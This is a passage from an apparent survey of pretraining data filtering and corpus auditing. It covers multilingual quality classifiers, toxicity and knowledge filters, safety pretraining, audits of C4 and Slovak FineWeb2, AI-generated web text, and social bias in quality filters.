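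### Quality classifiers in other languages

FineWeb-Edu's classifier works poorly on Portuguese pages. Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025), in *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, had GPT-4o rate 120,000 Portuguese pages with a translated version of FineWeb-Edu's prompt. They trained a classifier on 110,000 of the ratings and tested it on the rest. At a threshold of 3, their classifier had an F1 of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for FineWeb-Edu's.

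The English classifier had a precision of 0.45 and a recall of 0.50. If these are averages over accepted and rejected pages, a program that rejected every page would score nearly the same, because only about a tenth of the pages were educational. A developer who used the English classifier to filter Portuguese pages would probably keep almost none of them.

To test the selected pages, Almeida and colleagues continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter English model on 80 billion tokens of Portuguese text, with and without another 20 billion tokens from educational and scientific pages. The model trained with the extra pages scored higher at first, lower for more than half of the training, and up to 1.5 points higher near the end. This is weak evidence for the classifier because the extra pages also let the model train longer before repeating any text.

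Results for Romanian are more encouraging. Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025), in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, used Gemma 3 12B to rate over a million pages from FineWeb2 and trained a small classifier on the ratings. They then continued training Llama 2 7B on the 6.4 billion tokens that passed. The resulting model scored higher on Romanian translations of MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag than a model trained on the same amount of unfiltered text. In English, FineWeb-Edu's filter had lowered HellaSwag scores.

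The same kind of filter also changed the mix of topics differently in Romanian and English. After filtering, the Romanian text had much less about science and technology than the English text, and more about finance and food. Food pages made up similar shares of both corpora before filtering, which raised their share in Romanian and lowered it in English. Negoiță and colleagues used a different topic classifier for each language, which may explain part of the difference. The rest would depend on which pages are available in each language and how the rating model scores them when prompted to look for "educational" content.

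#### One classifier for many languages

Rating pages separately in every language is expensive, and few models can do it well in small languages. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) instead translated about 5 million pages from 100 languages into English and scored the translations with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers. They then trained a small neural network to predict each score from an embedding of the original page. The finished classifier needs no translation, because the embedding model produces similar embeddings for similar content across languages.

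Across English and 20 other languages, 1-billion-parameter models averaged 41.4% when trained on pages chosen by the adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier, compared with 38.5% without a quality classifier. A version of the classifier trained only on English pages did nearly as well. This is consistent with the Portuguese result because the original FineWeb-Edu classifier uses an embedding model built for English.

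English training examples could still lead a classifier to discard local knowledge. Sabolčec and colleagues checked this with CulturalBench, a set of questions about customs in different countries. They took a partly trained model with 8 billion parameters and trained it further on 63 billion tokens selected by each classifier. The model scored 57.6% before the extra training, 59.3% after training on text selected by the English-only classifier, and 61.6% with the classifier trained on 100 languages and English. However, the test had no model trained on unfiltered text for comparison.

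The team did make that comparison on INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge in many languages. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 38.0% after training on unfiltered text, 38.2% with the adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier and 38.6% with the adapted DCLM classifier. The filters had no clear effect on regional knowledge.

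## Filters for toxic and dangerous content

A quality classifier can't replace a filter for harmful text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found that documents with high toxicity scores also had higher quality scores than documents with low ones. Books are a likely reason, since they combine well-edited prose with a lot of swearing and sex. Quality filtering also made the team's models produce more toxic text. Developers therefore use separate filters for pornography, abuse and, more recently, dangerous technical knowledge.

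### Three ways to find harmful text

A sex-education page might include the sentence "If a condom breaks during sex, emergency contraception can still prevent a pregnancy." All three common kinds of filter can remove this sentence by mistake.

An address blocklist filters pages by their web address without checking their text. A sentence that would be kept on a hospital's website would be removed from a teacher's site that someone had listed as adult. The filter also keeps any page, however harmful, on a domain that nobody has listed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes blocking risky sites as common but not standardized.

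A word blocklist matches words without regard to context. C4's banned words came from a public list of "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words". If "sex" is on the list, the filter removes every page that contains the word, including any paragraphs about other subjects, but keeps a page that recommends starvation in polite language.

A classifier can score text for toxicity as well as for quality. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, was trained on online comments that annotators had labeled for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity. Dolma's fastText classifier was also trained on Jigsaw's comment data. Sexual words in such comments often appear alongside abuse, so a classifier may give the sentence about condoms a high toxicity score. A topic classifier may correctly detect that the page is about sex, but a pipeline may then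 remove the page along with pornography.

#### How often the filters are wrong

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala et al., 2025) tested Perspective API on 491 web pages. Two specialists had separated pages that promote harm from pages that only discuss it, such as advice on recovering from addiction. Perspective found 51% of the harmful pages, and 80% of the pages it flagged were harmful. It missed so many partly because the test included misinformation, illegal activity and self-harm, which it wasn't designed to detect. GPT-4o, given a detailed prompt, found 79% of the harmful pages, and 87% of the pages it flagged were harmful, but running a model of that size over a whole crawl would be very expensive.

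The team also used the prompt to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. Harmful sexual pages made up 2.2% of the Common Crawl sample, 0.5% of C4, which filters by a list of words, and 0.9% of FineWeb, which filters by a list of web addresses. Pages promoting hate or violence made up 0.2% of the Common Crawl sample and 0.3% of each of the other two, so the lists evidently work mainly against pornography.

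Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, studied the opposite mistake, flagging text that people would keep. They ran two word lists, including the one used for C4, and two classifiers on sentences from Common Crawl, then asked two linguistics students which sentences they would remove. The students would have kept 88.5% of the flagged text. The true share of mistakes is probably lower, because the team deliberately chose many sentences on which its filters and other moderation tools disagreed. All the sentences mentioned gender or regional origin, because the team mainly wanted to know which groups the filters flag too often.

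### What toxicity filtering costs a model

Longpre and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4, without its word list, and used Perspective API to remove documents above different toxicity scores. They then measured how often the models produced toxic text, how well they could identify it, and how well they answered questions on other subjects:

| Documents removed | Training data left | Change in average question-answering score |
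|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |
| Toxicity below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7 |

Heavy filtering reduced toxic output, but it also made the models worse at identifying toxic text. The model in the last row, trained on data with the least toxic documents removed instead of the most toxic, identified toxic text best on every test set. This matters for content moderation, where a model has to recognize abuse.

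What a filter removes seems to affect question-answering scores more than how much it removes. Longpre and colleagues note that the toxicity filters may have lowered scores simply by leaving less text, but their quality filter left 73% of the data and raised the score by 1.2, while the toxicity filter that left 76% lowered it by 2.0. They trained only one model per setting, so the small differences could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the steady decline from one threshold to the next.

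The toxic output came from base models, which have had no training after pretraining. For the other two results, the team first fine-tuned each model, meaning they trained it further on examples of the task. Fine-tuning evidently did not make up for what the filter had removed. None of the models had been trained to converse politely and helpfully, as developers now do to reduce toxic output, so the study couldn't show how filtering interacts with that training.

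### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, studied that interaction by adding toxic text instead of removing it. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on each mixture of C4 and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive discussions. They raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, while keeping the amount of C4 text the same. A difference between models therefore couldn't come from a loss of clean text, as it could in Longpre and colleagues' study.

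They expected toxic text to help because a network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts overlap. A concept that is rare in the training text may overlap heavily with unrelated ones, so that suppressing it damages them too. In a toy experiment with tiny networks, adding training examples of a rare pattern reduced its overlap with other patterns. In the larger models, simple classifiers applied to the network's internal activations recognized toxic text better after training with 25% 4chan, by about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points on average.

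The team then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. Steering shifts a model's activations away from toxicity as it writes. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, one marked as better. The table gives toxicity scores from Perspective API on a scale of 0 to 100, for responses to two sets of prompts:

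| Method | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

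The base model trained with 4chan text was clearly more toxic, but every method left it less toxic than the C4 model. The DPO result is the most useful for developers because DPO is common and adding 4chan text barely changed the model's ability to predict ordinary text (the loss was 2.73 with 4chan and 2.71 without, where lower is better).

The strong steering result is less impressive than it looks, because steering raised the loss to 3.23 for the 4chan model but only to 2.88 for the C4 model. A fairer comparison is between the strongly steered C4 model and the 4chan model with medium steering, which had a similar loss of 2.85. That 4chan model scored 8.2 for toxicity on ToxiGen, less than half the C4 model's score, but 14.3 on RealToxicityPrompts, slightly higher than the C4 model's 13.3.

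The experiment by Li, Chen and colleagues is good evidence that removing nearly all toxic text can make a small model harder to detoxify, but it doesn't show how much a developer should leave in. They call their result a "definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic text, which is too strong a claim for an experiment with two small models per mixture. Steering worked less well when the share of 4chan text went above 10%. A corpus with 10% 4chan is also much more abusive than an ordinary crawl, in which Mendu and colleagues labelled 4.1% of pages as harmful, most of them for reasons other than hate or violence. With 5% 4chan, DPO still brought toxicity down to 33.9 and 19.9 on the two tests, well below the C4 model's scores.

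### Rewriting harmful pages

Developers can rewrite harmful pages instead of keeping or removing them. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) with both a language model and a small classifier, and used the higher score. They then had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite harmful pages with added context, in forms such as lectures and podcasts, which produced over 100 billion tokens.

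In one example, a rewrite turns a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. The printed excerpt links lynching to racism, which the original caption didn't do, but it leaves out Duluth and 1920. A rewrite meant to preserve facts can evidently still lose them.

The team also turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and then into moral lessons. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations. All the models then had the same safety training, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, followed by ordinary training on school mathematics problems. The table shows how many harmful requests they answered at the end:

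| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a safety score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |

Before the mathematics training, the unfiltered model and the full safety version both answered almost no harmful requests. This harmless task undid much of the unfiltered model's safety training, which had therefore changed the model only superficially. The full version held up better, answering only 8.4% of requests when the team also marked harmful passages with a special token during pretraining and then steered the model away from text likely to lead to that token.

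Training only on the safest pages gave the worst result. Maini and colleagues argue that a model can't learn how to respond to harmful material it has never seen. This fits the 4chan experiment, but a five-point difference is a weaker result than the 19-point drop from adding all three kinds of synthetic text. Much of that drop came from the refusals and moral lessons, which teach the behaviour the test measures, so the drop is better evidence for adding such lessons to pretraining than for rewriting web pages in general.

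### Keeping out specific knowledge

Filtering looks more effective when the aim is to keep a model ignorant of a technical subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology that could be relevant to weapons, using a public set of questions that stands in for truly dangerous knowledge. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program looks for terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the main pretraining corpus, pass without further checks.
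2. A classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those that score above a threshold. This spares pages that use the same terms for harmless purposes.

The stronger version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every document with at least two terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main corpus and 9.36% in the last phase of training, which used more specialized text. The weaker version filtered the main corpus in the same way but used the classifier in the last phase, where it removed 4.96%. The full two-stage filter took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

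*Deep Ignorance* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, those trained on filtered text did no better than chance on the biology questions. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, but still worse than the unfiltered model. The paper found no overall loss on MMLU without its biology subjects, or on tests of common sense and reading. But these benchmarks would hardly reveal a gap in harmless specialist biology, and Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, acknowledge that the filter removed many harmless documents.

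#### Why knowledge may be different from toxicity

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge because few documents contain it. A model can't state an obscure laboratory result if the filter removes every page that reports it. Toxicity, however, is a general tendency that doesn't depend on special facts. A model can learn insults from novels, threats from news reports and contempt from political arguments, then combine them in ways that appear in no text a filter has screened.

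This is a hypothesis that reconciles separate studies, none of which compared the two kinds of filtering. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had no conversation training, and their tests measured knowledge. The 4chan experiment and *Safety Pretraining* measured behaviour in smaller models, in some cases after conversation training. A direct comparison would filter the same corpus once for a scientific subject and once for toxicity, train a model on each version, and then give both models the same later training.

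In their review, Casper and colleagues cite one study in which filtering failed to keep out narrower scientific topics and another in which it had little effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss model. They suspect the details of the filters matter, but developers often don't publish how much text they removed.

### Filtering words instead of pages

A document filter has to keep or remove a whole page, even if only one sentence is about the unwanted subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to leave biology and other subjects intact. One of their sample pages describes a greenhouse that saves water and mentions in passing that sterile growing conditions prevent food poisoning. A token filter can remove that remark and keep the rest.

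One experiment tested two ways to filter medical tokens. In the first, the model reads the tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. In the second, a placeholder replaces them, so the model never sees them. A small classifier with 224 million parameters identifies the medical tokens using the words on both sides, because a word like "virus" may refer to an illness or a computer program.

To measure the effect, Rathi and Radford compared the computation behind two models that predict medical text equally well:

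slowdown = computation used with filtered text / computation needed with unfiltered text

At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed about a thirtieth of the computation to reach the same level as a model trained with document filtering, and less than a seven-thousandth to match the placeholder version. The effect grew with model size, although even the largest model tested was small. After training to answer questions, all the filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They did not get noticeably worse in subjects outside biology and medicine, but the token-filtered models did slightly worse in biology.

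#### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Rathi and Radford then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse ordinary questions notably more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

This seems to contradict the finding that a model needs to see toxic text to recognize it. Rathi and Radford explain that a model with no medical training only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. Toxic language is harder to separate because it consists largely of words the model has seen in other contexts. In a further test that supports their explanation, the filtered models could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered model, but they were worse at telling neurology from infectious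 disease.

### How long the effects last

Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can train it further, so a filter is of limited use if a little more training restores the knowledge it kept out. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering was far more durable than methods that try to suppress knowledge in a finished model. Their filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one after training on about 300 million tokens of text on the unwanted subject, and training on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford found a similar advantage in models with 1.8 billion parameters. The model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as much medical text to catch up with the unfiltered model as one whose medical knowledge they had tried to remove after pretraining.

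Filters for behaviour have a weaker record. O'Brien and colleagues found that versions of a filtered model from the *Safety Pretraining* project did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered models. The project's own results, reported by Maini and colleagues, were more encouraging, but they were measured after further training on harmless mathematics.

Filtering has limited durability even for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms, and that their filtered models could still use information supplied in the prompt. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose. The models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins while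 keeping most of their ability on others, and the effect grew as model size increased from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. But it was less durable than in O'Brien and colleagues' models, because restoring the lost performance cost only about $80 in computing time, even for the largest model.

The difference may depend on how easily someone can get the missing data. O'Brien and colleagues expect that the expertise needed to assemble suitable text will be a bigger obstacle than the computation, while Maiwald and colleagues' estimate assumes that the data is already available.

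## What audits find in finished corpora

Many filtering mistakes become visible only when someone examines the whole corpus, which is too large for anyone to read. C4 is small by current standards, but a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 1,000 years to finish it.

### Ways to examine a corpus

The simplest audit is to read a random sample, as Kreutzer and colleagues did to check language labels. Samples are good at showing common problems and bad at showing rare ones. If a defect affects a share p of documents, the chance that a sample of n documents contains no example of it is:

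chance of missing the defect = (1 − p)ⁿ

An auditor who reads 300 documents will almost certainly see a defect that affects 5% of the corpus, but has a 70% chance of missing one that affects 0.12%. In a corpus of 26 million documents, the rarer defect would affect more than 31,000.

A program can count the tokens in every document and total them by website, date or document length without anyone reading the text. This quickly exposes a site that takes up too much of the corpus, but a spammer who spreads pages over thousands of web addresses may not stand out.

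Full-text search uses an index that lists the documents containing each word. It works well for precise questions, such as whether the corpus contains a particular test question or phone number. It can't find problems nobody thought to look for, and exact searches miss reworded copies.

To see what a filter removed, auditors have to compare the finished corpus with the rejected text, which developers often don't publish. Recently, researchers have let a language model query a corpus, follow up on oddities and write a test for each defect it finds. The model can miss defects, and people have to check its findings.

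### What was in C4

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) used most of these methods on C4. Google had released scripts for building the corpus, but running them cost thousands of dollars. The auditors published three ready-made versions: the finished corpus, one without the banned-word filter, and one filtered only for English.

The largest source by number of tokens was patents.google.com. Wikipedia and news sites such as the New York Times also ranked high. US military sites contributed 58,394 pages, about 0.02% of the tokens.

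Just over half of a sample of pages came from servers in the United States. For every 10,000 American pages, the sample had about 340 from India, 6 from Pakistan and 3 from Nigeria, although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is only a rough guide to where a page comes from, because many sites use servers abroad.

#### Machine-translated patents

Google's patent site machine-translates foreign patents into English. More than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from offices that require another language, such as those of Japan and China. Some older patents had also been converted from scanned pages by optical character recognition, which misspells or drops words. The share of machine translations may be lower than a tenth, since some offices also accept translations from applicants.

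#### Test questions

The auditors also searched C4 for benchmark items. A match matters most when it includes the answer. XSum tests whether a model can summarize a news story in one sentence, and 15.5% of its reference summaries were in C4. A model trained on C4 could have memorized those summaries instead of learning to summarize.

Other matches are less worrying. In QNLI, a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. C4 contained 53.6% of the sentences, which come from Wikipedia, but only 1.8% of the questions. The auditors found no copies of standard classification tests with their answers, even in the unfiltered crawl.

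#### A bias in the text and in a model

The audit also compared a model's bias with the text in C4. UnifiedQA, a question-answering model based on the C4-trained T5, answered 294,000 questions that gave no basis for choosing an answer, such as which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. Of the 15 ethnicities tested, "Jewish" was among the most favourably treated and "Arab" among the least.

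In C4 paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish", 73.2% of the words expressing sentiment were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in New York Times articles and absent in Al Jazeera articles. The auditors acknowledge they did not show that the text caused the bias in the model's answers. They also chose these two groups because that bias was so strong, so the match between the text and the model's answers is weak evidence about other groups.

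### What C4's banned-word list removed

The list of banned words was originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting them as users typed. To see what the list removed from C4, the auditors sorted 100,000 of the rejected documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care.

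The auditors then checked 22 kinds of identity terms and found that words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian" and "gay", were the most strongly associated with removal. In a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned these words, 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Most of the sampled removals fit the filter's purpose, but the filter also discarded ordinary pages about same-sex marriage and dating.

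To compare dialects, the auditors used a statistical model built from 60 million tweets with known locations and US census data on race and ethnicity. They gave each document its most probable label:

| Dialect label | Documents removed by the list | Share of finished C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
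| Other | 7.2% | About 2% |

The difference in removal rates is large, but the dialect labels are uncertain because web pages differ so much from tweets. The list also can't be the main reason African American English is so rare in C4, because its share would have been only about 0.11% without the list. Either the dialect model rarely recognizes it on web pages, or most of it was missing before the list was applied. For example, the crawl may have contained too little of it, or the language filter, which required a 99% probability that a page was English, may have removed it.

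The filter even affected T5's vocabulary. Google built the tokenizer from the cleaned text, so it splits "sex" into "s" and "ex".

### Comparing ten corpora

In *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues ran the same sixteen analyses on ten English corpora, including C4, RedPajama and The Pile. They looked for duplicate documents in C4 by comparing hashes, because comparing the full text of every document would have taken over 800 GB of memory.

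#### Duplicates

About half the documents in RedPajama were exact copies of others. In the Pile, the share was over 60% because its developers had deliberately repeated some sources. C4 had no exact duplicates, but a count of document lengths revealed near copies. When far more documents have one exact length than have nearby lengths, a template probably produced them. One such group in C4 came from a reverse phone directory, with a different number on each page.

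#### Personal data

The team searched for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses by their typical patterns, then checked 100 matches of each kind by hand. They estimated that C4 contained 7.6 million email addresses and 19.7 million phone numbers. The English part of mC4, which is far larger and less filtered, had about 201 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers. In C4, 99% of the email matches were correct, but only 56% of the apparent IP addresses were real. Checking matches doesn't reveal how many addresses the patterns missed, such as those written with "at" instead of the @ symbol.

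#### Benchmarks

Elazar and colleagues looked for 82 test sets in four corpora. They counted a test item as present if all parts of its input appeared in the same document, with or without the answer. For 15 test sets, at least 5% of the items were in one of the corpora. RedPajama contained more than half the items from eight of these, and every item from COPA, a test of cause and effect. Godey and colleagues found that quality classifiers can greatly increase the share of leaked questions, so such results depend on the filters as well as the crawl.

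The audit also helped improve Dolma, a later corpus. Dolma's developers, some of whom worked on both projects, used the audit to find noisy repeated phrases and bugs in their deduplication.

### Searching trillions of tokens

Search indexes have since grown to cover more than half of a current training set. In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) indexed 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train Apertus, an open Swiss language model. The previous largest index, Infini-gram, covered 4.6 trillion tokens. Infini-gram finds exact phrases in milliseconds, but the Apertus index also makes it easier to search for approximate matches and combinations of terms.

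The team used its index to look for slurs, obscene words and the names of dangerous chemicals. One of its word lists has 403 entries for English but only 14 for Filipino, so a low count in Filipino wouldn't mean that the text is clean, even if the index covered every document.

### An agent audits Slovak web text

In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) had a language model search the Slovak part of FineWeb2, which contains 26.5 million documents from 351,844 web hosts.

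The agent, Claude Sonnet 5, could run unlimited queries on data such as web addresses and language scores, but it could read at most 300 documents per run. Its instructions described the pipeline's steps without naming any defects to look for. For each finding, it had to write a rule that selects the affected documents, count the matches in the whole corpus and read some of them. Three runs cost between $2.21 and $2.84 each and produced seven different findings.

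#### The content farm

The same content farm, a network of sites that exist to attract search traffic, appeared in all three runs. It had 1,408,437 documents, which were 5.32% of the corpus's documents but 12.3% of its words because they were long. Programs had assembled the pages from scraps of news, financial glossaries and unrelated questions and answers. The pages were on 2,851 subdomains of Google's free hosting service. The subdomain names combined random letters with phrases such as "akozbohatnut" (how to get rich).

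The farm passed the pipeline's filters. Its average language score was 0.98, and its pages differed enough that deduplication found no near copies. Šuppa and colleagues tried stricter settings: a higher language threshold, a lower limit on near copies, and a requirement that three other language identifiers also label the page as Slovak. Together, these would remove only 13% of the farm but 48% of everything else.

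The farm was almost absent before 2022 but made up 38.7% of the Slovak documents in one snapshot from early 2023. An audit of older snapshots would have missed it.

#### Checking the findings

A native speaker labelled 255 documents without knowing why they had been chosen. A document counted as defective if it was not mainly Slovak or was useless as text:

| What the rule selects | Share of corpus | Defective in sample |
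|---|---|---|
| Content farm | 5.32% | 74% |
| Adult spam (three overlapping rules) | 0.20–0.39% | 83–100% |
| Mixed Czech and Slovak | 0.17% | 81% |
| Czech labelled as Slovak | 0.12% | 53% |
| Machine-translated articles on "slo." addresses | 0.28% | 7% |
| Random documents, for comparison | – | 8% |

The labels supported every finding but one of the seven, the one about machine-translated articles. The agent had noticed Russian words in these articles' web addresses, but the annotator saw only fluent Slovak text, and the guidelines allowed decent translations. The agent may therefore have been right about the articles' origin but wrong to treat them as a defect under these guidelines.

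One person did all the labeling, with only 12 to 21 labels per finding. The checks also don't show how much similar spam the rules miss. The team trained no models, so the farm's effect on a model's Slovak is unknown.

#### Tests for the next crawl

Each rule became a test that fails if the share of documents the rule selects grows by more than a fifth. The full set of tests scans all 26.5 million documents in 0.7 seconds because it uses only information calculated during earlier processing. Running the language model on every document would cost at least $12,000. However, the tests catch only known patterns. For example, the test for the content farm would miss the same spammers if they moved to another hosting service.

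#### Simple sampling did as well

The team also gave the same model samples of 300 documents, chosen in four simple ways, and asked it to propose rules without using any tools:

| Method | Documents read | Rules confirmed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, three runs | 173–197 each | 2, 3 and 3 | $2.21–$2.84 each |
| Lowest language scores | 300 | 4 | $1.03 |
| Random sample | 300 | 2 | $1.22 |
| Disagreement between language identifiers | 300 | 2 | $1.16 |
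| Most near copies | 300 | 2 | $1.06 |

Reading the documents with the lowest language scores confirmed more rules than any run of the agent, at less than half the cost. The agent also measured each defect across the whole corpus and explained why the pipeline had missed it, but a person could do this for the simpler methods with some extra work. A developer with a new corpus could reasonably start by reading samples, then use an agent to investigate any problems found in them.

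### AI-generated text in the crawl

The Slovak farm's patchwork is easy to recognize on reading. Text from a modern language model is much harder to spot, and programs that detect it make many mistakes. Researchers can correct an overall count for these mistakes if they know the detector's error rates. In its simplest form, the correction is:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

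If a detector catches 70% of AI-written pages, wrongly flags 5% of human-written pages, and flags 20% of all pages in a corpus, then about 23% of the pages are AI-written.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, applied a more detailed version of this correction to 5.1 million Common Crawl pages. To measure false positives, they ran their detectors on pages from before 2022, which should contain almost no AI text. The main detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language, so an uncorrected count would have been far too high for some groups of pages.

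By one estimate, about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com sites but about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. The non-English figure is less certain because the detector found only 36% of the AI text in non-English tests.

#### Whether filters remove it

The estimate by Visokay and colleagues covers pages before quality filtering. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) examined English pages that had already passed Dolma's heuristic rules. The study tested 15 such pages from each of 117,069 sites and counted the sites where it judged most of the text to be AI-generated. The share was 2.0% among sites first archived in the second half of 2022 and 25.0% among those first archived in the first half of 2025.

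The share fell to 20.9% for early 2026, but this figure comes from only 2,839 sites. The detector also misses text from newer models, so the true shares are probably higher. It recognized none of 67 test sites the team made with a commercial AI website builder in September 2026.

These results show that a great deal of AI text gets past heuristic rules, as one would expect of fluent prose in complete sentences. They don't show what share the rules removed. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a page of program-generated nonsense in the released FineWeb corpus and concluded that pipelines check a document's form but not whether its content is correct.

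Quality classifiers may favour AI text. DCLM's was trained partly on GPT-4's answers, and FineWeb-Edu's gave pages higher scores after a language model had rewritten them. But no study seems to have compared how often such classifiers keep AI-written and human-written pages on the same subjects. Nemotron-CC's developers also added some AI text on purpose, so not all of it should be treated as damage.

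### Why closed models are hard to audit

Every audit described here needed access to the corpus, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models. Elazar and colleagues link the secrecy to growing competition between developers. Publishing a corpus can also expose its owner to complaints about copyright and personal data.

Outsiders therefore depend on what developers choose to report. OpenAI disclosed that a bug had left some benchmark questions in GPT-3's training data, which nobody outside the company could have checked. It found the bug after training and decided retraining was too expensive.

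The European Union's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The Act suggests listing the main data collections and describing other sources in words. Such a summary could show that a developer used Common Crawl, but auditors couldn't use it to search the training data for a person's phone number, draw a sample of documents or find out which pages a filter had rejected.

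## Whose writing the filters remove

Web pages rarely state their author's income, ethnicity or dialect, so researchers studying whose text a filter removes have to infer who wrote it. They have used school locations, websites' "about" pages, the dialect of a text and the names of people mentioned in it. Most of these studies measure scores or removal rates, and very few also train a model.

### School newspapers and GPT-3's filter

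For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality classifier from OpenAI's description and used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. School newspapers cover similar subjects across the country, and each school's address can be matched to census data about the area.

The team averaged the scores for each school and fitted a regression to 968 schools. Scores run from 0 to 1, and each coefficient estimates the effect of one feature while the others stay the same:

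score = 0.076 − 0.069 × rural share + 0.059 × graduate share + 0.010 × log₂(home value) + 0.006 × log₂(pupils) + terms for school type and pupils per teacher

For example, one school might be in a fully urban county, in an area where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. Another school of the same size and type might be in a fully rural county, in an area where 20% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $200,000. The formula's estimate is about 11 percentage points higher for the first school, with 7 points from the urban location and about 2 each from education and home values.

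These features explain only 14% of the variation between schools, and subject matter has a much larger effect. In a separate regression on 10,000 opinion pieces, articles entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The regression on schools doesn't account for subject, so part of the gap between areas may come from what the pupils write about.

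The gap is also poor evidence that urban pupils write better, because the filter's score hardly matched other measures of quality. Articles from unreliable news sites scored about as high as those from reliable ones. For English exam essays, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

All the schools used the same website template, and Gururangan and colleagues think their sample misses the poorest and the richest schools. OpenAI also kept some low-scoring pages at random, so a low score didn't always mean removal. Newer classifiers have different positive examples and could rank the same schools differently.

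### What website owners say about themselves

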